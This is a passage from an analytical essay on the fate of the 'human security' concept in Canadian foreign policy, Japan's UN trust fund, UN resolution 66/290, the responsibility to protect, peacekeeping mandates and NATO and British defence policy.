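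A parliamentary committee took up the matter in late 2010. Asked about the terms "gender equality" and "child soldiers", the department's legal adviser, Alan Kessel, said, "Nothing has been stricken," and produced recent ministerial statements that used "gender equality", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #40 for Status of Women in the 40th Parliament*. He pointed out that the committee's briefing relied entirely on *Embassy*'s article. A week later a law professor, Gaëlle Breton-Le Goff, told the committee that "human security" had disappeared from Canadian foreign policy. She also took her list of lost terms mainly from *Embassy*, according to the Standing Committee on the Status of Women's *Evidence* (2010). Her own research was on sexual violence and gender, so her testimony on human security adds little to the press report.

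At the same meeting, an opposition member produced better evidence, a May 2009 email from Jamieson Weetman, a civil servant attached to the minister's office. Weetman had told nearly two dozen colleagues that the minister's staff tended to change or remove language in letters and speeches, and warned that some of the changes were "more than simply stylistic". The committee then summoned him and other officials. In the Standing Committee on the Status of Women's *Evidence* (2011), Weetman describes the changes as suggestions that started a conversation. David Angell, the director general responsible for human rights, says that nobody issued a directive. The officials also cite recent statements in which ministers used some of the disputed terms.

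The officials may well have been right that no list of banned words existed, and some of the terms did come back. But a civil servant whose drafts keep returning with the same phrase changed will learn to leave it out, even without a directive. The argument in Parliament was also mostly about other phrases, and the passages that members read from Weetman's email mention child soldiers, humanitarian law and the responsibility to protect, but not human security. Small's account is the best evidence that the government shelved that term, and it is supported by the *Embassy* report and the change in how the ministry described its work. The reason was probably political, since the anonymous diplomat and Small both connect the term with the Liberals, and the official evaluations had favoured keeping the program.

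### Work without the label, and the years since 2015

Small adds in a note that the Conservatives did not stop work on all the issues the Liberals had gathered under human security. He thinks the campaign against child and forced marriage by John Baird, a later Conservative foreign minister, could easily be called a human security initiative. The example also shows how easily supporters of a broad concept can claim credit for work they did not start.

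Elissa Golberg, who ran the ministry's stabilization and reconstruction task force, told the Standing Committee on the Status of Women in 2011 that the task force had spent about $32 million in the previous fiscal year on issues related to women, peace and security. That is more than three times the annual budget of the old Human Security Program. The sums are not strictly comparable, because the task force paid for larger projects in countries in crisis and "related to" can cover a lot. Still, they show that cutting the program did not mean cutting everything it had covered. The program itself seems to have continued for a time as the Glyn Berry Programme, named after a Canadian diplomat who died in a bombing in Kandahar in 2006. Both names appear in an archived list of abbreviations from Global Affairs Canada, as the ministry is now called.

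The Liberals returned to office under Justin Trudeau in October 2015, and Small considered in a 2016 essay whether they should revive the agenda. He wanted an explicit human security approach limited to a few issues, such as refugees and the empowerment of women, and warned against a "nostalgic reprise" of the 1990s. Russia and China had made war between states a serious danger again, and human security was no answer to that. The term was also no longer new, and Japan had promoted it far more consistently than Canada.

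Neither Trudeau's government nor that of Mark Carney, who succeeded him in 2025, has made human security the official doctrine again. Trudeau's government instead adopted an aid policy it labelled "feminist" in 2017. The older phrase is still in ordinary use. For example, Global Affairs Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database describes a 2023–2028 project in Lebanon that aims to increase "human security and gender equality" among migrants, refugees and their hosts. But the department lists its funding for work on crises and conflict under "Peace and stabilization".

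The four signs changed at different times.

| Sign | 2000 to 2005 | 2006 to 2015 | Since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Official doctrine and the name of a program | On the website in early 2007, then shelved | Occasional use in project descriptions |
| Stated scope | Violent threats, in 22 sub-priorities | Lapsed with the label | No new official doctrine |
| Resources | About $10 million a year | Cut under the old name; money for related work under other names | Under "peace and stabilization" and other headings |
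| Work on components | Courts, small arms, war-affected children and others | Continued on many issues | Continues on many issues, under other names |

Human security narrowed when Canada adopted it and faded after 2006, and other programs took over parts of the work. Hirsch and Levin expected support from practitioners to make an umbrella concept less vulnerable, and in Canada it did for a while. The department knew about the critics' complaints about breadth by 2003, and the program survived them. It later lost its name after a change of government that had little to do with those complaints.

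Their claim that components outlast their umbrella term fits the case better, though many of these components never depended on the term. Britain paid for much the same work as Canada under the name "conflict prevention", and Foreign Affairs Canada put the budget of Britain's global fund alone at £68 million in 2002/03. The landmine treaty also binds its members whatever they call their foreign policy. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from it over the winter of 2025–26, citing the danger from Russia, which is the kind of threat that Small thought human security could not address.

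## How did the broad version survive in Japan and at the United Nations?

In Japan, the term "human security" has outlasted more than ten prime ministers, and the opposition kept using it when they governed from 2009 to 2012. In Canada, it was one party's foreign policy and was dropped when that party lost power. The broad version suited Japan. Article 9 of the Japanese constitution renounces war and the use of force to settle international disputes, so Japan could do little of the military work that freedom from fear sometimes required, such as sending soldiers to protect civilians. But it had plenty of money, and for most of the 1990s it gave more foreign aid than any other state.

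Japan contributed about $13 billion to the Gulf War of 1991 but sent no troops to the fighting, and its allies criticized it more than they thanked it. Under the broad definition of security that UNDP proposed in 1994, which included food, health and a steady income, a country could contribute to security directly by building clinics and wells.

Japan's prime minister, Keizo Obuchi, took up the idea in a speech in Hanoi in December 1998, when a financial crisis had put millions of people in East and Southeast Asia out of work. He promised a trust fund at the United Nations. Japan founded it in March 1999 with about 500 million yen, or $4.6 million, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *The United Nations Trust Fund for Human Security* (2021). According to *United Nations Trust Fund for Human Security*, by the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), the fund at first had no framework for what human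 security meant for its work, and most of the money went to health, education, agriculture and small infrastructure. Aid agencies had already been funding such things for decades.

The Commission on Human Security supplied a framework. It began work in 2001 under Sadako Ogata, who had just led the UN refugee agency for a decade, and the economist Amartya Sen. In its 2003 report, the commission defined the aim as protecting "the vital core of all human lives" in ways that enhance people's freedom and fulfilment. It declined to list what belongs to that core, because what people consider vital varies between societies. It named two methods, protection and empowerment. States and other institutions provide protection from above, while empowerment helps people act for themselves. UN texts on human security still use both words. In 2004 the UN Secretariat set up a small Human Security Unit to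 run its trust fund for human security.

Japan wrote human security into its aid charter in 2003, and that year added the phrase to the name of an existing scheme of small grants for local projects such as schools and wells. Its latest charter, from June 2023, makes human security a guiding principle of Japanese aid. In his report *Human security* (2024), the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also calls it the central tenet of Japan's national security strategy. That description is generous, since the strategy Japan adopted in December 2022 is better known for a plan to raise defence spending to 2 percent of national output and acquire missiles that can hit an attacker's territory. Guterres took his examples largely from surveys in which governments described their own policies.

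### From a promised definition to a "common understanding"

At the 2005 World Summit, heads of state and government gave human security one paragraph, number 143, in a long final document. They recognized that all individuals are entitled to freedom from fear and freedom from want, and committed themselves "to discussing and defining the notion of human security" in the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. Separate paragraphs covered the responsibility to protect, the doctrine on mass atrocities.

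The discussion took seven years and did not produce a definition. In 2010 the Assembly still recognized a need to agree on one. But at a debate in April 2011, some delegates argued that a legal definition would be counterproductive, and the talks turned to a looser "common understanding". Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, describes this change in *Follow-up to General Assembly resolution 64/291 on human security* (2012) and proposes a text of 12 points. He received written comments from ten governments, a group of Pacific island states and the Human Security Network. Eleven members joined in the Network's comments, and Canada was not among them.

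Japan led the final negotiations together with Jordan, which then chaired the Network. The UN General Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 10 September 2012 as resolution 66/290, *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security*. In it, the member states agree that human security is "an approach to assist Member States" in dealing with widespread challenges to their people's survival, livelihood and dignity. Their common understanding of human security has eight clauses.

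| Clause | What it grants | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The right to live in freedom and dignity; freedom from fear and from want for everyone, especially vulnerable people | Nothing |
| (b) | Responses that centre on people, cover all the relevant problems, fit local conditions and aim at prevention | Nothing expressly |
| (c) | Equal consideration of civil, political, economic, social and cultural rights | Ranking one group of rights above another |
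| (d) | Nothing | Treating human security as part of the responsibility to protect |
| (e) | Nothing | The threat or use of force; coercive measures; replacing state security |
| (f) | National ownership, with solutions that suit local realities | A single solution for all countries |
| (g) | The primary role for governments, with support from outside and more cooperation with civil society | Outside support that the government has not requested |
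| (h) | Respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity | Interference in domestic affairs; new legal obligations for states |

Sartori tested a concept by asking what it excludes. The resolution excludes many methods and obligations, but it covers any threat that is widespread enough, so a government may apply human security to cholera, bank failures or civil war. Other countries can act on these threats in the name of human security only as far as that government consents.

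Clause (h) weakens the entitlements in clause (a). Everyone is entitled to freedom from want, but no state takes on a new duty to provide it. A farmer whose government lets her go hungry can still appeal to any human rights treaties it has ratified, but the resolution gives her no additional legal claim against it. The landmine treaty, by contrast, gives its members duties with deadlines.

The consent requirement also narrows the scope, though the text does not acknowledge this. UNDP's original list included freedom from torture and repression by one's own state, and clause (c) of the resolution still covers this by giving civil and political rights the same standing as the rest. But the Assembly also affirmed that projects the trust fund pays for should have the consent of the state where they take place. A government that tortures prisoners is unlikely to consent to a UN project against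 torture. Political security therefore remains a component on paper, but the fund can work on it only where the government wants the help.

Ban's draft already contained most of the exclusions, but the negotiators tightened several of them. He had ruled out the threat or use of force, and they added "coercive measures", a phrase diplomats commonly use for sanctions. He had written that human security and state security "are mutually dependent upon each other". The final text omits that sentence, and with it the suggestion that a state which neglects its people endangers itself. Ban had also referred to the "responsibility of the international community" to support governments. The resolution gives the international community only a "role" and uses "responsibility" for governments' obligations to their own citizens. This small change removed the one phrase that sounded like the doctrine of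 the responsibility to protect.

### Who asked for the exclusions

The Assembly debated Ban's draft on 4 June 2012, and UN press officers summarized the speeches in *Human Security ‘More than an Abstract Concept’*. Egypt's delegate said the long argument over the concept reflected sceptics' suspicion "that it might be used to justify unwanted interventions in vulnerable countries", and had never been about the concept's value. He wanted the Assembly alone to handle the subject, not the Security Council, which can authorize force and gives five states a veto. Venezuela's delegate shared this worry and called the concept a possible "Trojan Horse" for moving the Assembly's business to the Council.

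Other delegates asked for specific exclusions. Cuba wanted no link with the responsibility to protect, no use of force and no new legal obligations. Malaysia wanted to rule out humanitarian intervention and "even harmful sanctions", since it could not accept creating insecurity in the name of human security. Russia insisted that no country should impose its own view of the concept on others. China's delegate said that human security remained above all a development issue. That would make it a matter for aid and economic growth, and leave little room to criticize how a government treats its opponents. India also wanted development to be central, and warned against treating economic and social questions as security problems.

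These states' motives varied. Syria, whose government was fighting an uprising, spoke strongly for sovereignty and against any link with the responsibility to protect. It had an obvious interest in keeping outsiders away. Brazil made a similar request but also asked for evidence of what the trust fund's projects had achieved, a fair question since the fund had by then supported more than 200 of them. Mexico supported the concept but was as firm as Cuba that it should create no legal obligations.

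Japan supported the exclusions, which the sceptics had not forced on it. Its delegate praised Ban for separating human security from the responsibility to protect and for ruling out force, and said that everyone should avoid misusing the concept. Japan had promoted a version without soldiers since 1998, so it gave up very little by accepting the exclusions. The United States, which had resisted Axworthy's agenda, also spoke in favour and stressed what governments could do for their own citizens.

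Scholars who wanted an exact definition of human security mostly hoped to make the concept more useful. At the United Nations, Russia, China, Malaysia and Brazil wanted one largely so that nobody could stretch the concept to justify intervention. The concept's supporters preferred to leave the definition open. Switzerland advised against a precise definition because it might limit the concept's use. Jordan, speaking for the Human Security Network, said there should be no general ranking of threats and that each state should be free to choose its own priorities. The concept's strongest supporters were thus asking the Assembly to preserve what Paris had complained about, the lack of help for officials in setting priorities.

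Australia's delegate said that many states already put the principle at the centre of their policies "even if we do not label it as such". He meant this as praise, but it is also a reason to doubt how much the concept adds, because states that adopted these policies without the label might have done so even if nobody had invented the concept.

### One fund and one main donor

The resolution gave the concept no budget, and the Assembly only invited member states to "consider voluntary contributions" to the trust fund. Japan had announced $10 million at the June debate, but this was not an increase. Japan's payments had been falling for a decade, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs's yearly figures.

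| Japanese fiscal years | Japan's average payment per year |
|---|---|
| 1999–2003 | $44.6 million |
| 2004–2008 | $20.6 million |
| 2009–2013 | $12.2 million |
| 2014–2018 | $7.9 million |
| 2019 | $5.5 million |

The first figure includes $55 million for rebuilding Kosovo and East Timor and for the return of refugees, so particular wars partly explain its size. But the decline continued long after those wars had ended. The highest payment was $72 million in the 2001 fiscal year, and the payment for 2019 was less than a tenth of that. By then Japan had given a total of about $436 million, more than half of it in the first six years. Japan's total foreign aid did not shrink nearly as much. It is well over $10 billion a year, so by 2019 the fund was getting less than a thousandth of it.

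Other countries have not made up the difference. The fund is open to any donor, and more than a hundred governments had joined the 2012 consensus, but Japan provided all of the fund's contributions in 2018, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Evaluation Sheet for Contributions to International Organizations* (2019, in Japanese).

Demand for the grants meanwhile rose. In an earlier assessment, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan reported a dramatic increase in applications and connected it with the resolution, though the rise began before the Assembly voted. There were around 20 applications a year up to the 2010 fiscal year. For later years the ministry counted applying agencies, with repeats, and found 75 in 2011, 201 in 2012 and 121 in 2013. The two counts are not comparable, since several agencies usually apply together, but UN agencies clearly wanted the grants.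 The unit that assessed their applications had six staff at the end of 2014. In April of that year the UN had moved it from the humanitarian affairs office to the Secretary-General's own office, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Evaluation Sheet for Contributions to International Organizations* (2021). The move raised the unit's standing while funding was declining.

A project in Nigeria's Middle Belt is fairly typical of what the United Nations Trust Fund for Human Security (UNTFHS) supports. Drought has pushed herders south into farming country, where they and the farmers fight over land. UNTFHS (2026) reports that the project gave relief supplies to more than 21,000 displaced people, built 89 houses for about 500 of them and trained 200 people in growing crops and pasture. The project also set up a forum and local committees in which farmers and herders can settle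 disputes. Other projects have connected 501 families in Tripoli, Lebanon, to a drinking water network. UNTFHS (2025) describes work that helped fishing communities in the Dominican Republic resist drug traffickers.

The Nigerian project fits UNDP's original argument well. Drought, hunger and violence worsen one another there, and an agency that dealt with only one of them might achieve little. The fund looks for this kind of connection, and generally pays for joint projects by two or more UN agencies. In Jamaica, one of its grants paid for what the fund calls the country's first joint initiative by several UN agencies. This is the best evidence that the concept changes what people do, because the agencies might otherwise have worked separately. It is harder to tell whether they do better work as a result, because the fund mostly reports how many people took part or benefited, and seldom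 compares them with people in similar places that had no project.

The fund's totals should also be read with caution. In *A Fund for our times and tomorrow's challenges* (2026), a brochure for possible donors, UNTFHS reports 325 programmes in over 110 countries, which reached more than 108 million people. Japan's payments up to 2019 come to about four dollars for each of those people, so being "reached" cannot have meant very much for most of them. The fund also presents its grants as seed money that attracts larger sums. Guterres gives the example of the Aral Sea region of Uzbekistan, where $3.8 million from the fund led to a new regional fund that raised $20 million. But according to the brochure, all the additional money raised so far comes to $116 million, which is at most 27 cents for every dollar that Japan alone has paid in.

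### New threats and the same gap

In 2022 UNDP returned to human security with a special report, *New Threats to Human Security in the Anthropocene*. The report began by observing that people were, on average, living longer, healthier and wealthier lives than before, yet felt less secure. Even before the COVID-19 pandemic, six out of seven people in the world felt insecure. UNDP linked this insecurity to declining trust and argued for applying human security to a new generation of connected threats. It also added solidarity, both among people and between people and the planet, to the Commission's emphasis on protection and empowerment.

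The finding supports UNDP's case that rising income alone does not make people secure. But the survey measures feelings, and people can feel less secure even as King and Murray's index improves and violent deaths fall. An official who wanted fewer people to feel insecure also could not tell from the survey whether to start with wages, crime or the climate.

The Human Security Unit has also added an eighth dimension, technological security, to the seven listed in 1994. It has funded projects against online fraud and harassment in Uzbekistan and Vietnam.

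The Assembly has given the subject less attention. Ban had asked it to request a progress report every two years. It requested one, which he delivered in 2013. The next came from Guterres in January 2024, and member states met informally that April to discuss it. World leaders had promised in 2005 that the Assembly would define human security. The United Nations' *Summary Informal Meeting of the General Assembly on Human Security* (2024) reports that many member states valued human security as a unifying framework, but some were still concerned about the lack of a definition.

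The unit is still active. In June 2026 it supported the first Human Security Award ceremony in New York, and in July it invited UN agencies to apply for a new round of grants by 4 December. On 16 and 17 September it held a conference in Rome with two research institutes on how human security might help Europe. The fund's total number of programmes has risen by 68 since the end of 2019, or about 11 a year. If Japan has kept paying at its 2019 rate, that would leave roughly half a million dollars for each new programme, unless the fund has drawn on savings or found other donors. The brochure doesn't list the fund's donors or income.

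Nordic officials and researchers also discussed human security in Stockholm, Helsinki and Oslo in early 2026. They broadly agreed that it was more relevant than ever but that governments had not invested in it consistently.

At the United Nations, the label is secure and its stated scope is wider than it was in 1994, but resources are very small and states have no obligations. This is a mild form of dilution, since some joint projects would probably not have happened without the fund. The larger work on the components, such as vaccination and food aid, is done by agencies that have far bigger budgets and were doing it long before the fund existed.

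The exclusions of 2012 probably helped the label survive, because they removed the reasons to oppose it. Egypt's delegate, for example, had voiced the fear of intervention, but the country has since taken several of the fund's projects. According to Guterres, one of them provided lessons for Haya Karima, the government's large programme against rural poverty.

Japan's own policy is harder to classify. Its charter includes the term "human security", and billions of dollars of aid officially follow the principle, so on paper neither the concept's scope nor its resources have shrunk. But the principle applies to all of Japan's aid and so excludes none of it, and Japan was building schools and wells before it adopted the term. Only the trust fund gives the concept its own budget, and Japan cut its payments to the fund by more than nine tenths while continuing to promote the idea.

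## What became of the ideas that grew out of the narrow version?

The responsibility to protect and the protection of civilians in war, which Canadian diplomats had promoted under the name "human security", were both established at the United Nations by the time Canada shelved the term. Krause (2007), in *Towards a Practical Human Security Agenda*, counted both among the policies that had taken hold under the concept. From 2019, NATO and the British Ministry of Defence adopted the phrase itself for military purposes.

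### From the commission's proposal to the 2005 text

In 1994 the UN withdrew most of its peacekeepers from Rwanda during the genocide of the Tutsi. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop attacks on Kosovo's Albanians, without authorization from the Security Council. Many people thought the withdrawal was shameful and the bombing illegal.

The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, which Canada sponsored, looked for a rule that would cover both cases. Its 2001 report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, started from a state's duty to its own people instead of an outsider's right to intervene. If a state could not or would not protect its people, the duty passed to other states, which should try to prevent the harm, react if prevention failed, and help rebuild afterwards. World leaders accepted the name and the basic idea in paragraphs 138 and 139 of the 2005 summit document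 but left out much of the rest.

| Question | Commission, 2001 | World Summit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| What harm justifies force? | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, including deaths from neglect, state collapse or natural disaster | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
| When may other states step in? | When the state is unwilling or unable to act | When peaceful means are inadequate and the authorities are "manifestly failing" |
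| Who decides? | The Security Council first; if it fails to act, the General Assembly or a regional organization | The Security Council, case by case |
| What about the veto? | Permanent members should not use it to block a rescue unless their vital interests are at stake | No limit |
| What tests must force meet? | Right intention, last resort, proportionate means, reasonable prospects | No list of tests |

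The shorter list of harms soon limited how the doctrine could be used. In May 2008 Cyclone Nargis killed more than 80,000 people in Myanmar, and the military government obstructed foreign aid. Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister, suggested invoking the responsibility to protect. The commission's version could have covered a disaster that a government refused to address. But Edward Luck, the UN's special adviser on the doctrine, called this a misapplication, because governments had agreed to apply the doctrine only to the four crimes. To use the 2005 text, Kouchner would have had to show that the generals' obstruction was a crime against humanity.

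The narrowing also made the doctrine more precise than human security. International law already defined genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and most acts of ethnic cleansing fall under one of them, so an official can say what the doctrine excludes, which was Sartori's test. Governments gave up little by accepting it, because the Council could already authorize force and its permanent members kept their vetoes.

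### Libya

In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters in Libya, and the protests became an armed revolt. The UN Security Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. Gaddafi's troops then advanced on Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and he promised to show no mercy there. On 17 March the Council passed resolution 1973, which allowed "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation. Ten members voted for it, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The Council had never before authorized force against a functioning government to protect that government's own people.

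Air strikes stopped the advance within days. NATO took command at the end of March and kept bombing until late October, after rebels had captured and killed Gaddafi. Russia, China and even South Africa, which unlike the other two had voted for the resolution, complained that NATO had turned a mandate to protect civilians into one for regime change.

NATO's defenders replied that nobody could protect Libyans from an army while leaving it free to attack them. That is a reasonable argument for bombing tanks outside a city, but some allies went further. France dropped weapons to the rebels despite the arms embargo, and in April the American, British and French leaders wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. In 2016 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into a policy of regime change.

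Brazil responded in November 2011 by proposing "responsibility while protecting", under which force would be a last resort, the means would be proportionate, and the Council would monitor how states used its mandates. The first two requirements resemble tests that the commission had proposed ten years earlier. The 2005 summit had dropped these limits on intervention, as well as grounds for it, so governments that felt misled over Libya had no agreed standard to hold NATO to.

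In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters. Russia's ambassador said that the Council could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience. Russia might have protected the Syrian government even without Libya, because Syria was an old ally and let it use a naval base. But other states found Russia's argument about Libya persuasive.

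### The doctrine in 2025 and 2026

The responsibility to protect has kept its name and a special adviser at the UN, and it still covers the same four crimes. In 2021 the General Assembly made it a yearly agenda item, by 115 votes to 15 with 28 abstentions. The Assembly had adopted human security by consensus in 2012, after its supporters agreed that it would never involve force. The responsibility to protect still has opponents because it could involve force.

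Guterres called the responsibility to protect "an unfulfilled promise" in June 2025, according to Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025). On 6 July 2026, 50 states and two regional organizations spoke in the General Assembly's debate on behalf of 89 countries, fewer than half of the UN's members. The overwhelming majority of speakers reaffirmed paragraphs 138 and 139 of the 2005 World Summit Outcome, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026). The Centre campaigns for the doctrine, but the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly* also describes broad support.

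Critics and supporters both complained about selective use of the principle. In the debate, twenty speakers representing 68 states referred to Gaza and the rest of the occupied Palestinian territory when discussing double standards. Cuba's delegate objected that no clear criteria determine who decides when the principle applies. Mexico, also speaking for France, reported that 118 states supported their joint proposal for permanent members to refrain voluntarily from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The proposal revives one of the commission's ideas from 2001, but it does little unless the permanent members most likely to use the veto join it.

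Much of the debate was about preventing atrocities at home. Twenty-four speakers, representing 63 states, wanted governments to build prevention into all levels of their work, for example by appointing officials to coordinate it. Very few speakers mentioned a particular country. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect describes this as a departure from earlier debates, but also notes that speaking time was short. Indonesia's delegate wanted to address root causes such as poverty and inequality through development, without coercion or unilateral sanctions. This approach brings back some of the broad agenda as a way to prevent atrocities, but offers little to people whose government is already killing them.

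### Protecting civilians as a peacekeeper's job

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a town that the UN Security Council had declared a safe area, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. A small force of Dutch peacekeepers did not stop them. Many peacekeepers at the time had orders to watch a ceasefire or escort aid, and could use force only in self-defence.

Canada sat on the Security Council in 1999 and 2000. In February 1999, while Canada held the presidency, the Council debated the protection of civilians in war and asked the Secretary-General for recommendations. A series of resolutions then made protecting civilians a regular task for peacekeepers.

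| Resolution | Date | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| 1265 | September 1999 | Agreed to consider how peacekeeping mandates could better help civilians |
| 1270 | October 1999 | Authorized a mission in Sierra Leone to protect civilians "under imminent threat of physical violence" |
| 1674 | April 2006 | Reaffirmed paragraphs 138 and 139 of the summit document |
| 1894 | November 2009 | Told missions to give protection priority when deciding how to use their capacity and resources |
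| 2155 | May 2014 | Refocused the mission in South Sudan on protection and dropped the word "imminent" from that task |

The Council reused the Sierra Leone wording, with variations, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Darfur and elsewhere. In 2025 five of the UN's eleven peacekeeping missions had a mandate to protect civilians, and more than nine in ten UN peacekeepers served in them. The five were in the Central African Republic, the Congo, South Sudan, Lebanon and Abyei, an area that Sudan and South Sudan both claim.

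From the start, the task covered only physical violence, so peacekeepers had no equivalent duty to protect a village from hunger or cholera. The Sierra Leone mandate also applied only within the mission's capabilities and in the areas where it had troops, and the host government kept its own responsibilities. These limits are sensible for a battalion with a few helicopters and a district the size of Belgium to patrol, but they also make it easier for a cautious commander to justify staying in camp.

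Commanders have often used them. In 2014 the UN's internal auditors examined 507 attacks and other incidents involving civilians described in earlier mission reports, and found that peacekeepers had responded immediately to only about one in five. Yet when civil war broke out in South Sudan in December 2013, the UN mission there opened its bases to people fleeing the fighting and later sheltered more than 200,000 of them. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013) found in a statistical study of African civil wars that fewer civilians died in attacks where the UN had deployed more troops and police. This is good evidence for sending peacekeepers, though it doesn't separate the effect of the mandate's wording from the effect of having armed peacekeepers nearby.

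Protection mandates have outlasted Canada's doctrine. Their survival never depended on the term "human security", and Russia and China, which had little sympathy for Axworthy's agenda, voted for the Sierra Leone mission. The mandates also receive far more money than anything still called "human security". The UN approved about $5.4 billion for peacekeeping in the year to June 2026, whereas Japan had given the human security trust fund less than half a billion dollars in two decades.

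But a mandate ends when its mission does. Mali's military government told the UN to leave in 2023, and the Security Council ended the mission that year. The joint UN and African Union force in Darfur had closed at the end of 2020. War returned to the region in 2023, and in October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, captured El Fasher and killed many civilians, with no peacekeepers there to intervene. That month the UN announced it would send home about a quarter of its peacekeepers worldwide because member states, above all the United States, had not paid enough.

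### "Human security" in uniform

NATO had policies and guidelines on individual topics before it grouped them under the name "human security." It adopted a policy on human trafficking in 2004, guidelines on children in war in 2012 and on sexual violence in 2015, and a policy on protecting civilians in 2016. It created a Human Security Unit in 2019, partly to make this scattered work more coherent, according to *An Evidence-Based Framework for NATO's Human Security Approach* (Gilder and Linsdell, 2026). At their Madrid summit in June 2022, the allies adopted NATO's *Human Security Approach and Guiding Principles* (2022), which groups five topics under human security.

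Britain started earlier and defined the term more broadly. Its Ministry of Defence issued a first policy in January 2019 and replaced it in 2021. The current version, *JSP 985 Human Security in Defence* (2024), lists all seven of UNDP's components as "factors" and adds an eighth, information, to cover disinformation. It also has six cross-cutting themes, which mostly match NATO's topics.

| UNDP component, 1994 | NATO's five topics | British policy |
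|---|---|---|
| Economic | None | Factor |
| Food | None | Factor |
| Health | None | Factor |
| Environmental | None | Factor, including climate |
| Personal | Protection of civilians; sexual violence in conflict; human trafficking; children in armed conflict | Factor; themes on the same four topics, with sexual violence under women, peace and security |
| Community | Protection of cultural property | Factor; theme on cultural property |
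| Political | None | Factor; theme on corruption |

NATO says its human security approach comes from the United Nations, but four of the approach's five topics are mainly about violence or coercion, and none is about poverty or disease as such. The approach is therefore a version of freedom from fear, limited further to places where NATO operates.

The British list is as long as UNDP's, but the armed forces use it differently. If a British brigade plans to destroy a bridge, the food component should prompt a planner to ask whether the town beyond it will run out of grain and whether hungry residents will join the enemy, but it does not give the army a general duty to feed the town. The ministry acknowledges that human security is broader than its mandate, and describes the approach as both morally right and useful to forces that have to "fight and win". UNDP had hoped to move money from armies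 to development, whereas the British armed forces use the seven components to do their own job, with less harm to civilians if all goes well.

*The Logic of Human Security and Why it Matters* (2026), a Wavell Room article by the security analyst Toby Fenton, argues that this use is faithful to the original. Fenton says human security was always meant to solve the problem of war by understanding how feelings of insecurity lead people to violence. UNDP hoped to prevent conflicts, but it also regarded a child's death from hunger as a loss of security, whether or not it led to violence. By Fenton's logic, a famine among people too weak to fight would be a low priority.

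Gilder and Linsdell report that even within NATO, different parts of the alliance have developed their own interpretations of human security, and that NATO has not yet agreed what the military contribution to it should be. They also object that NATO relies on a UN approach that barely exists. They overstate the UN's silence since 2012, given the trust fund's work and Guterres's 2024 report, but they are right that the UN offers no detailed guidance for soldiers. The term has also returned to the Canadian government, where the defence department announced in 2024 that it was looking to develop a human security approach.

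Political support has weakened since 2025. Gilder (2025) points out in *Human Security must remain on the NATO agenda* that NATO's summit declarations of 2022, 2023 and 2024 all mentioned human security, but the June 2025 declaration from The Hague did not. The omission alone is weak evidence, since the declaration was very short and left out many other subjects. Gilder also notes that the Pentagon had drastically cut its office for reducing civilian harm, which had contributed much of the thinking behind NATO's work on protecting civilians.

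In July 2025 NATO moved the office of its special representative for women, peace and security out of the Secretary General's office. The representative is also responsible for human security. DW's *NATO ex-employees accuse the alliance of going DOGE* (2025) quotes a former official who called the reorganization an attempt to please the Trump administration and a serving official who said it was about efficiency. Some staff told DW they had been encouraged to keep such work out of sight, whether or not by official order.

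The work has continued, with more emphasis on its military value. In February 2026 the CIMIC Centre of Excellence's *Factsheet MC2HS and its role in military operations* (2026) described the military contribution to human security as necessary for lasting military success. The special representative was still in post that May, when a NATO general told a conference that the women, peace and security agenda was also "a military capability", according to NATO (2026). Staff have good reason to emphasise military value when they need support from governments preoccupied with Russia. Doing so may protect their work, but it also makes any part of the agenda without a military benefit harder to defend.

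Britain has a similar gap between its stated policy and its spending. The ministry's policy remains in force, with its next formal review due by 2028, and the Defence Academy still runs a course for human security advisers. But the centre of excellence that the government announced in 2019 had not opened by April 2026, according to Wavell Room. In March 2026 the Cabinet Office said it was closing its separate funding portfolio for gender and national security, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Integrated Security Fund* (2026), though it kept £0.8 million a year for an advice service on women, peace and security. The government nevertheless described its commitment to that agenda as "unwavering" in its reply in the International Development Committee's *Peace under pressure*.

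If NATO dropped "human security" tomorrow, most of its five topics would still have their own policies, and soldiers would still have to obey the laws of war. The overall concept is less secure because NATO has not yet made it doctrine. Peacekeeping mandates are more secure in one respect, because the Security Council has to renew most of them every year and decide whether to keep protecting civilians among a mission's tasks. The General Assembly must then approve a budget. The yearly debate on the responsibility to protect requires no such decision, so governments can praise the principle without committing troops or money.

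## Why does adoption by governments narrow a broad concept?

Canada narrowed human security to protection from violence. The United Nations kept all seven components but gave them very little money, and NATO took up mainly the topics its soldiers already dealt with. At least six processes could produce results like these. Some narrow a concept, others dilute it or make it fade, and several can operate in one ministry at once.

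### Money and mandates

The most familiar way a broad concept narrows is through budgeting. A minister announces a broad aim, and officials have to divide a fixed sum among its components and then report what the money achieved. They tend to favour components with a known cost and a measure that can improve within a year or two. Components without such a measure lose money in each budget round, and someone may eventually rewrite the definition to match the spending.

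*How should policy actors respond to buzzwords?* (Richardson, Durose and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar in English health care. British governments have said for generations that prevention is better than cure, but prevention can mean anything from reducing poverty to telling people to exercise. A recent reform in England set up Integrated Care Systems, partnerships of health bodies and local councils whose aims include prevention. Two of the researchers held eight focus groups with 61 people involved in these partnerships.

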